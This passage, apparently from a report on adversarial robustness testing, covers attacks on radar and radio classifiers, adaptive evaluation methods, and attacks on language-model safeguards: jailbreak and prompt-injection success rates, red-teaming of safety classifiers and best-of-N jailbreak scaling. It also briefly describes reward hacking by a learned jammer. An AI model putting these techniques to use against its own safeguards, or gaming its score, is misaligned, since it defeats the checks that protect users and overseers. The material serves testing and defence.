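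Choosing a component by its accuracy on clean data can also mean choosing the one most vulnerable to a strong attack. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) trained three modulation classifiers that differed only in the length of signal they examined. The classifier with the longest input was the most accurate on clean signals. Once the perturbation had more than about 3 percent of the signal's power, the order reversed, and the classifier with the shortest input was the most accurate. A longer input gives the network more evidence, but it also exposes the network to more of the attacker's signal.

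Noise trials still measure the receiver's performance in thermal noise and simple noise jamming, but they don't establish an upper limit on the damage from interference of the same power designed by an opponent.

### From the attacker's antenna to the classifier

The main reply to these experiments is that a real attacker has to transmit the perturbation. In a simple model, the receiver gets

r(t) = h₁x(t) + h₂δ(t) + n(t),

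where x is the original signal, δ is the perturbation and n is noise. The factors h₁ and h₂ describe how each path weakens its signal and shifts its phase. The attacker designs δ, but what arrives is h₂δ, perhaps at the wrong moment and with noise on top. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) models the channel in much this way and finds that success depends largely on what the attacker knows. The attacker in that study knows the statistics of the channel, the training data and the classifier itself, which is a lot for an enemy to know.

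The National Academies also object that much of the research assumes unimpeded access to the model. They consider such attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with their usual protections. But they warn that an attack developed on a more accessible model may work on the real target, as it did in the radar study. Even a leak of the training or test data would help an enemy find inputs that make the component fail.

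Flowers and colleagues simulated the radio path. In their scenario, a transmitter perturbs its signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper while keeping the message readable to a friendly receiver. The share of bits that the friendly receiver gets wrong is a practical measure of how much a perturbation damages the message. They assumed that the transmitter had access to every parameter of the eavesdropper's network.

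An attacker with direct access to the network's input could push accuracy below random guessing, about 9 percent for 11 classes, using a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power. Random noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same. Over the simulated channel, the attack could still reduce accuracy to about zero for one simple modulation with no noticeable rise in bit errors, but the perturbation had 40 percent of the signal's power, and the result held only at signal-to-noise ratios above 15 dB. In noisier conditions, a weaker perturbation forced the transmitter to raise its power by about 2 dB to keep the same error rate. For a modulation that carries twice as many bits, reducing accuracy to below 20 percent meant raising the transmitter's power by 4 dB, to two and a half times its original level.

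In one example, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to undo the attack and restore the correct classification on average. Flowers and colleagues saw no such effect in two other examples, so a receiver can't rely on noise for protection.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022), a perturbation designed to work on any input was 36 percent less effective when the attacker could not synchronise it with the radar's samples. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) examines classifiers that recognise individual transmitters. An attacker who had to detect a transmission before reacting did worse against these classifiers than one whose perturbation covered the whole signal, but better than one who broadcast continuously without alignment.

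*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a test with real radios. One radio broadcast the perturbation while another sent and received the signals, with random delays between the two. The attack became only moderately less effective. But the radios were in line of sight, which made the attack easier than one on a moving aircraft behind a hill.

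The reply is a good reason not to treat success rates of 67 or 100 percent as forecasts for the field, but it is a much weaker defence of the old assumption. Poor timing mainly hinders a separate attacker who interferes with another's signal. Operators who want to keep their radar from being recognised, or to disguise their jamming, can add the perturbation to their own transmission, so the two are aligned from the start. The channel and the attacker's limited knowledge remain obstacles, but an attacker can prepare for some of the distortion. In simulations by Xing and colleagues, 256 perturbed signals they had selected beforehand still caused misclassification under every time shift and phase rotation they tried.

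They acknowledge that these simulations left out echoes from terrain and some effects of fast motion, and that they have yet to run tests on radio hardware. Their method also took about 0.8 seconds to compute each perturbation, 40,000 times the length of the simulated radar's pulse. A jammer that knew the radar's waveform might do some of this work in advance, but one that had to respond to each new pulse could not.

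The National Academies found that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, so attacks that succeed in the laboratory may overstate the danger. They also found that defences designed against known attacks don't work against novel ones, so laboratory tests in which a system resists attack may understate it. An opponent may not even need a perturbation, as with the four-mode radar.

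### Smooth response between test points

Design of experiments estimates performance at untested settings by interpolation. According to the Department of Defense, this works only if the response is continuous and the scatter of results at the tested points indicates how large the errors between those points can be. Learned components can violate both conditions. When they do, the method tends to overestimate how predictable the component is and to miss its worst failures.

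Physical systems can also change abruptly. An aircraft's behavior changes quickly near the speed of sound, and conversation over a voice link becomes much harder as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Engineers know where these changes occur and can test around them. For most learned components, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur, and they may be scattered throughout the envelope instead of at its edges. A tester may also be unable to reproduce a failure, because a second run never supplies exactly the same input.

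One signal in the study by Flowers and colleagues shows how interpolation can fail. As they strengthened the perturbation, the network began to misclassify the signal, but at the highest strengths the wrong label had only a narrow lead. A tester who measured only the weakest and strongest perturbations and interpolated between them would have missed the stronger failure in the middle. In the classical theory, detection probability never reverses direction like this.

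Testers may also vary the wrong factors. Tate gives the example of PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images. An analysis of the pixels that influenced it showed that it almost ignored the road surface and relied on features that mark areas outside the road. Engineers who used their test runs to compare kinds of asphalt would have learned little about how it steers.

Design of experiments can still be useful for measuring average performance, because averaging over many signals smooths out the sharpest jumps, which appear for individual inputs. The Department of Defense suggests using it for that and searching for the worst cases separately. Tate also retains it for identifying which factors matter. He describes a tool from Johns Hopkins University that fits a model to a system's simulated performance, finds regions where performance changes steeply, and runs extra tests there.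 Tools like this are only as good as the simulator, so part of the evidence for the system then depends on the simulator's accuracy instead of on flight tests.

### A fixed configuration

The assumption of a fixed configuration can hold for a learned component. If engineers freeze its parameters before the test and keep them frozen, its configuration is as fixed as a CFAR detector's. The Department of Defense says that test configurations are no longer fixed, but this is true only if the component's owner keeps retraining it or lets it learn in service.

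Retraining is harder to check than a change to a threat library. When an engineer rewrites one library entry, the others stay the same, so testers can concentrate on the new entry and any that overlap with it. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so a component that improves on mode four may get worse on mode one. If testers treated each version as a new system, each would need its own run of 59 successful flights, or 708 flights a year with monthly retraining.

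Freezing the component avoids this expense but lets the opponent keep exploiting any weakness. The owner must therefore choose between keeping a component that has a known weakness and older test evidence, and using a repaired one that has little test evidence. Retraining on field data also risks poisoning, which the National Academies call an inherent trade-off.

Testers can easily detect lost performance on cases they already know by rerunning stored tests on every version. The Department of Defense recommends keeping test data from the whole development history, and says that repeat tests of systems that continue to learn should cover worst-case as well as average performance. Tate points out that such tests don't show what a system might become, which operational testers now have to predict in addition to their traditional task of judging the system as it is today.

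### Independent and representative trials

The calculation behind the 59 flights assumes that future conditions will resemble a random draw from the test conditions. Suppose a receiver always fails in 1 percent of those conditions and works in the rest. It has a 55 percent chance of passing, the same as any other receiver that is 99 percent reliable, and it should pass if nobody chooses the conditions. But an opponent who finds the bad conditions and can recreate them could make it fail every time.

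Testers also have less reason to assume that different systems fail independently. If two receivers each miss a radar 5 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 0.25 percent of the time. If they share a weakness, both could miss it as often as 5 percent of the time. The transfer rates that Xing and colleagues found suggest that an air force could reduce this risk somewhat by buying different kinds of networks from different suppliers, but that the failures would still be far from independent under attack.

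The old calculation is still valid for natural variation and a stated mix of conditions. It is also still useful for a single mode or a single kind of attack, where testers have fixed what the opponent would otherwise choose.

### A clear criterion of success

When a classifier identifies an emitter, it is right or wrong, so testers can score it as they would a conventional receiver, but they still have to decide which errors matter most. The National Academies note that a targeting mission may need high precision (most reported targets are real), while surveillance may need high recall (the system reports most of the real targets). The same component could therefore be fit for one mission but not the other.

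The criterion is least clear for software that chooses its own actions, such as a jammer that selects a technique. Several responses may be acceptable, and the result depends on what the radar does next. Tate compares identifying which of a system's capabilities led to success to working out which players are winning games for a basketball team.

Developers train such software to maximise a numerical score, and the Department of Defense wants testers to verify that this score matches the mission's goals. If it doesn't, the software may learn to earn a high score without achieving those goals, which is called reward hacking. A jammer that earns a point whenever a hostile radar's signal disappears would also earn one when the radar switches to a mode its receiver can't detect. Testers on an instrumented range can avoid that mistake by recording whether the radar lost the aircraft, as they already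 do for conventional jammers.

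## How can a test include an opponent who adapts?

Testers can include an opponent by acting as one. They study the component, search for inputs that make it fail, and report how often the search succeeds. The experiments with random noise on signal classifiers showed that random trials are a poor substitute for this search. An adaptive evaluation also has to target the specific defence being tested. Running a well-known attack with its default settings is a weak test because its designers tuned it against older defences.

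### What the attacker wants and may do

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that nobody can say which results count as failures without a threat model. For example, an attacker who writes a malicious program wants a scanner to let it through, and gains nothing if the scanner blocks someone else's harmless program. The attacker may change the file in any way that leaves the program working. Image research usually uses a different rule, that no pixel may change by more than a small amount. Carlini and colleagues concede that this rule matches real threats badly, but they expect a component that fails under it to fail under realistic rules too. For the aircraft's receiver, a sensible set of permitted inputs would be every waveform with which the radar can still track the aircraft.

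The attack has to stay within the range of attacks that the defence's makers say it can withstand. If they claim protection against changes up to a certain size, an attack that succeeds with changes twice that size may show that the claim has little practical value, but it doesn't refute the claim.

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the whole defence works except for a small secret, such as a key. The secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Drawing new random numbers for each input meets both conditions, but adding a fixed set of numbers to every output does not, since an attacker can find them by subtraction.

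### Searching for the worst permitted input

Let A(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for x, and let the loss L(f(x′), y) measure how wrong the component's answer is when the right answer is y. An ordinary test estimates the average of L(f(x), y). An adaptive evaluation tries to estimate

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ],

where the maximum is over all x′ in A(x) and E is the average over the test cases. A few hundred samples are often enough to estimate an ordinary average. The maximum is usually too hard to compute exactly, so testers approximate it by searching, and a weak search makes the component look stronger than it is.

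Testers can try all four radar modes, but they need guidance to search hundreds of signal values. If they have access to the component's internals, they can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Suppose a component accepts an input (a, b) when its score, 3a − 2b, is above zero, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. The input (0.5, 0.6) scores 0.3, so the component accepts it. The gradient of the score is (3, −2), so the attacker lowers a and raises b. The new input (0.4, 0.7) scores −0.2, and the component rejects it. The component would still accept the input after any of the other three combinations of full-size changes.

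In a neural network the gradient differs from place to place, so the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps:

x₍ₖ₊₁₎ = P( x₍ₖ₎ + η ∇L(f(x₍ₖ₎), y) ).

Here η is the step size, and P moves the result back to the nearest permitted input if the step has gone too far.

The choice of loss can matter more than the search method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes evaluations whose loss was such a poor proxy for success that even a perfect search could have missed a working attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares losses on 43 image classifiers. Replacing the most common loss with one that Croce and Hein designed, while keeping the same search method, reduced the classifiers' average accuracy under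 attack from 54.0 to 48.5 percent.

Other searches don't use the gradient. In a query-based attack, testers feed inputs to the component and adjust them according to its responses, which may be detailed scores or only final decisions. In a transfer attack, they find a damaging input on a substitute model and try it on the target, as Xing and colleagues did with radar jamming. People can also search by hand. These methods can be useful even when testers have full access to the component. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with queries than with gradients because the loss was hard to differentiate.

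### How long to search, and what to report

Next, testers raise the attack budget until the success rate stops rising. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long each search took to settle. If the success rate is still rising when the testers stop, the rate they report mostly reflects how long they searched.

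A plateau can also be misleading. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations, often at a poor result, and that where it stops depends heavily on the step size. Their version starts with large steps. It halves the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have helped, or when progress has stopped, and then resumes from the best point so far. Even a search that works normally has diminishing returns. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), examining more candidate changes at each step made the attack stronger, but only up to a point. A plateau is more convincing when several different kinds of search reach about the same level.

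The final score should use the strongest attack on each case. Suppose a gradient attack defeats a classifier on 60 of 100 signals, a query-based attack defeats it on 50, and both attacks succeed on 30 of the same signals. The classifier has failed on 80 signals, so its accuracy under attack is at most 20 percent. Reporting only the gradient attack would give 40 percent, and averaging the accuracy under each attack would give 45 percent.

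### When a defence hides the gradient

A gradient attack fails if the gradient is missing or misleading, even when damaging inputs are close by. This is called gradient masking, and simple arithmetic can cause it. A classifier typically computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If there are two classes and the right one leads by 2, its probability is 0.88, and the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the remaining 0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no decisions, but it raises the lead to 200 and shrinks the remainder to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the arithmetic commonly used for neural networks rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, although the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. Croce and Hein found almost this situation in a published image classifier, where dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make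 PGD work much better.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can make gradients unusable for an attacker. It may include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the input. It may change the input at random, so that a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Or it may use a chain of computations so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Testers can get around these obstacles by replacing the step that lacks a usable derivative with a smooth approximation, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long chain.

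They also list five signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- One large step succeeds more often than many small ones. A search with more steps should do at least as well.
- An attack that uses only queries beats one with full access, even though the attacker with full access could make the same queries.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some inputs. It should always succeed, because it could replace the input with one from another class.
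- Random sampling of permitted inputs, say 100,000 of them, finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

These signs can expose a bad evaluation, but their absence doesn't prove that an evaluation is good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues reported in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise to a network. Some cases of masking show none of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete.

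### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had claimed that these defences withstood attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent when each defence was used on its own, and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers attack the component and train it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. The better of the two kept 47 percent accuracy on a set of small photographs, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

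The share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation then rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They had selected the defences to cover a range of ideas before they knew which would fail, so the result does not come from picking easy targets. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the last did not reply. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence. The successful attacks were generally simpler than the ones in those papers and needed no new techniques.

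Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks with no settings to tune, so that results would not depend on the tester's skill. The four are two versions of their improved PGD with different losses, another gradient-based attack, and a query-based attack with 5,000 queries. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10 percent. AutoAttack became a common benchmark, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard of more than 120 models that lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known figure from any evaluation.

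Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. This is largely compatible with AutoAttack, which its designers present as a minimum test. Failing it is enough to show that a defence doesn't work, but a defence that passes still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it. Because AutoAttack's four attacks are public and fixed, developers may also end up with a defence that resists those attacks and little else.

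Language models may eventually do some of the design work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language-model agents to break 51 real implementations of image defences. The best agent succeeded 21 percent of the time. Another agent broke 75 percent of a set of simplified teaching versions but only 13 percent of the real ones, so success on the simplified versions was a poor guide to success on messy research code. These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do, because agents have improved a lot since then. The same paper counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective.

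Testers also depend on software that may no longer work properly. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 public projects and found that only five had changed their code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The median project stayed active for about 3.4 years. An old tool may still be sound, but testers should first run it against a component with a known weakness, because a broken attack makes a weak component score as well as a strongly defended one.

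Adversarial training has held up best. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in tests but heavily limited, because it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and protects only against the kind of attack used in training.

### Attacks on language-model defences

Much of this experience was lost when researchers turned to language models. Many tested new defences on fixed collections of known malicious prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences to find out how much those tests had missed. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and later at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference.

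Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. The researchers could choose from four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning (which uses feedback to train another model to write better attacks), evolutionary search, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, in case an attack had exploited the scoring software without getting past the defence.

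The table gives the attack success rate as the share of attacked cases in which the automated attack achieved its aim.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters for inputs or outputs | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
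| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In one of the clearest comparisons, a model trained to resist prompt injection failed in 2 percent of cases on a standard benchmark's fixed attacks, and in 96 percent when Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in the same setting. The benchmarks differ between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it does show that a low score on old attacks was almost useless for predicting how a defence would hold up against new ones.

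Human attackers defeated every defence they attacked. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants together succeeded in 100 percent of cases and the evolutionary search in 69 percent. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker. Still, the result is the opposite of what happens with images, where simple algorithms find damaging changes far more reliably than people do. Gradients are a poor guide for attacking language models because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. People can also invent a new approach when an old one stops working.

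### A safeguard classifier under sustained attack

Developers of language models also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on classifiers that the AI developer Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for one method that would get a model to answer eight prohibited questions. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the questions.

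| Version of the safeguard | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. A classifier could withstand every attack by blocking everything, so how often it flags real traffic also matters. In a month-long trial on real traffic, this classifier flagged 0.05 percent of queries.

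These results are much better than those of the 12 published defences, and they come from a demanding test in which people could change their approach over many hours. But the evidence that the production version improves on its predecessors is weaker than it appears from the table. If attempts were independent and the production version had the same failure rate as the earlier generation, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. With the failure rate of the two-stage version, they would find one or none about 48 percent of the time. The attempts also varied in quality, and the reward structure and questions changed between rounds.

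More seriously, expert attackers outside the reward programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find methods that worked against the two-stage version across the questions. The zero in its last column therefore depended on who was attacking. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, although government institutes and other outside groups also attacked various versions of the system.

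### When harm is hard to score

For the earlier generation, the same tests give 13 failures if an attack must work on six questions, or four if it must work on all eight. A modulation classifier avoids this difficulty because each signal has one correct label. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that language-model safety lacks an equally clear definition of failure. The attacker may enter any text, the aim is loosely defined, such as getting a "harmful" answer, and people can disagree about which answers are harmful. Non-experts may be unable to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

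Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, which causes further errors. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the defence may also fool the judge, which then records the defence's failure as a success. And if a defence blocks whatever its own judge classifies as unsafe, and the testers use the same judge, the defence always gets a perfect score. Testers can limit these problems by using a judge that isn't part of the defence and having people check a sample of its decisions.

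A usable definition also has to consider how much the attacker gains. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods of evading their earlier classifiers lowered a model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent with one method and 49 percent with the other. An attack that gets past a filter but leaves the model much less capable is a smaller failure than one that preserves its abilities, but a simple count of successful attacks weights them equally.

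Rando and colleagues discuss some replies to their complaint. One is that studying real threats instead of artificial ones may mean accepting loosely defined problems. Another is that stopping a jailbreak might be conceptually simpler than classifying images correctly under attack, because the model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour in every context. They recommend accepting imprecise scoring when researchers demonstrate an immediate danger, but using narrow, formal problems to measure scientific progress. A tester deciding whether a safeguard is fit for use can apply the same principle by fixing the questions, scoring criteria and failure threshold before the attacks begin.

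### Should testers assume that the attacker knows everything?

The case against full-knowledge testing is strongest in network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that look for intrusions in network traffic. Real intruders have no access to these systems' gradients, and the systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. The features the systems measure also constrain one another, so an intruder can't change each one freely. The paper cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, whose view *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." They found no concrete evidence that anyone had ever used gradients to evade intrusion detection, and they considered simple changes made without any knowledge of the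 model to be the most practical attacks.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of supposedly real-world cases. Some of the attacks would not have served any realistic attacker's purpose. In other cases, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. If such cases are typical, protection against full-knowledge attacks may be a poor use of a security budget.

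The lack of recorded cases is fairly weak evidence, though. An intrusion that evades detection may never be recorded, and investigators who find a damaging input usually can't tell how its maker arrived at it. The attacker may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, which is the same strategy with a less efficient search. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, secrecy gave one defence that relied on it only a little protection: an attack succeeded in 76 percent of cases without any knowledge of the defence, and in 95 percent with full knowledge.

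Full-knowledge and limited-access tests are useful for different decisions. In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues defend full-knowledge testing by arguing that a component that withstands it will also withstand less informed attackers, while the reverse does not hold. A full-knowledge test is therefore the right basis for a claim that must hold up after leaks and years of study by an enemy. A limited-access test gives a better estimate of the danger from today's opponents. Testers should report both scores when they can, because the gap between them shows how much of the protection depends on keeping the design secret. For the receiver, the full-knowledge score deserves more weight, since an enemy may capture the equipment.

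### Should the defender adapt during the test?

In nearly all of these evaluations, the attacker adapts but the defence stays fixed. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* that both should adapt. They study attackers who see only a component's final decisions and must send it many related queries to learn where its answers change. Each query may look harmless, but the sequence reveals the attack. A defence that remembers earlier queries can therefore recognise the attack and refuse to answer or give misleading answers, which a component that treats each input separately cannot do.

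One published defence rejected queries that closely resembled earlier ones, and other researchers got past it by changing how they chose queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that the new attack might have failed if the defence had concealed its rejections, but that an attacker might then have found another way to detect them. They propose using reinforcement learning to train the attacker and the defender against each other, so that each is tested against an opponent that adapts.

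An example with invented numbers shows how much the order of moves can matter. Suppose a receiver has two settings and a radar has two modes.

| | Radar uses mode 1 | Radar uses mode 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver in setting A | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Receiver in setting B | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The same equipment can have three different scores, each correct for a different order of moves. If the receiver must commit to a setting before the radar's operators choose a mode, the highest detection probability it can guarantee is 0.70, with setting B. If the operators commit first and the receiver responds, it can guarantee 0.95. If the receiver picks setting A at random 39 percent of the time, and the operators know the percentage but not the current choice, the detection probability is about 0.81 in either mode.

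The test should therefore reproduce the order of moves in actual use. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that owners normally freeze a model once they have validated it. The attacker then moves last, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, and letting engineers repair the frozen component during the test would inflate its score. If the component will change its settings or remember queries in service, testers should leave those functions on and tell the attackers how they work. Testers also have to check that the defender can adapt as quickly in the field as it did in the trial. If the operators can change modes faster than the receiver can change settings, the figure of 0.95 no longer applies.

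## How much can a clean test result prove?

When a test finds no failures, either the component is good or the test missed its weaknesses. Statistics can put an upper bound on the component's plausible failure rate, but the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, and an opponent can send others.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a filter screens requests to a language model. Testers draw 3,000 prohibited requests at random from a very large collection, and the filter blocks them all. If the filter would miss a share p of the collection, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance equals 5 percent when

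p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

By the same reasoning as for the 59 successful flights, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1 percent. The upper limit after n clean trials is about 3/n.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies this formula to critical errors such as misread amounts, and finds that a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 2,995 clean trials. It also considers systems that must meet a separate limit for each of several kinds of error. With five kinds, testers can keep 95 percent confidence overall by allowing each limit a 1 percent chance of being wrong, which takes about 4,600 clean trials per kind.

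The choice of formula matters too. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes an upper limit on the failure rate from Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers outcomes that are not simply pass or fail. For 3,000 clean trials, it gives a looser limit of 2.2 percent. A few failures also weaken the claim. The exact limit is about 0.16 percent with one failure in 3,000 trials and 0.26 percent with three.

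The calculation assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 requests were 30 requests, each worded 100 ways, and the filter treated all wordings of a request alike, testers would have only 30 independent trials and a limit of nearly 10 percent.

Easy cases can also inflate the result. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, studied software that estimates customers' ages in shops, where the serious error is accepting a child as an adult. They left out young children, whom the software would almost always classify correctly. In their simulations, they set the threshold just high enough to catch every under-age customer in the test, and the software flagged 18 to 29 percent of adults. Testers should therefore report the false-alarm rate next to a clean result.

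### A thousand attempts at a rare failure

Suppose an opponent draws requests from the same collection and the filter's true miss rate, p, is 0.1 percent, the highest rate that the test leaves plausible. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

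The test did not rule out a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. This is not a forecast, because the true miss rate may be much lower. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is at most 5 percent, testers would need about 58,400 clean trials.

An opponent who learns can succeed more often. Suppose the chance of success per attempt starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every 100 attempts as the opponent learns. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then 99.6 percent. After the first success, the opponent may be able to reuse the same request until someone repairs the filter.

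### Plotting success against the attack budget

Real cases differ in how vulnerable they are, so the success rate for single attempts isn't enough to predict the rate after many. For example, two filters might each let through 1 percent of single attempts. The first has a 1 percent chance of missing any request each time, so an opponent who tries a request 1,000 times will almost certainly get it through. The second always misses the same 1 percent of requests and always blocks the rest, so the opponent's success rate stays at 1 percent regardless of the number of attempts.

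*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula for the expected share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is 1 − E[P^k], where P is the chance that one attempt on a randomly chosen case fails. This share depends on the whole distribution of P, and for large k it depends most on the cases where a single attempt rarely succeeds.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this idea to predict the results of large budgets from small ones. They make n attempts on each harmful request and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the requests' chances of success. One of its parameters, α, controls how quickly the overall success rate S grows:

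S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if attackers succeed on 40 percent of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts about 70 percent within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three attacks, two language models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The usual method, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true one, was off by 12 points on average and never guessed too high. If all 100 attempts on a request fail, this method predicts that no later attempt will succeed, although by the 3/n rule each attempt could have as much as a 3 percent chance.

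The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts allowed. Against one model, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals succeeded less often on the first attempt than one that uses a trained model to write misleading suffixes. By 15 attempts the random attack had overtaken the suffix attack, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for the suffix attack. Testers who compared only first attempts would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous.

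These forecasts assume independent attempts on the same set of requests, so they don't cover an attacker who learns or switches methods. A beta distribution also assumes that no request is impossible, so the formula always predicts complete success given enough attempts. The formula is safer for interpolation and modest extrapolation than for predicting the result of a million attempts.

A plot of success against budget should define success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts counting a case if at least one attempt succeeds with counting it only if every attempt does. If a request gets through half the time, ten attempts have a 99.9 percent chance of meeting the first criterion and a 0.1 percent chance of meeting the second. The first criterion is appropriate when an attacker needs only one success, such as one dangerous recipe, and the second when the attacker needs a method that works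 reliably.

### Failures too rare to count

Counting rare failures directly takes many samples. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a failure rate of about 10^(−r) to within 10 percent takes 10^(r+2) samples, or a million for a rate of one in 10,000. A rate that low can still matter in a language model that answers millions of requests a day.

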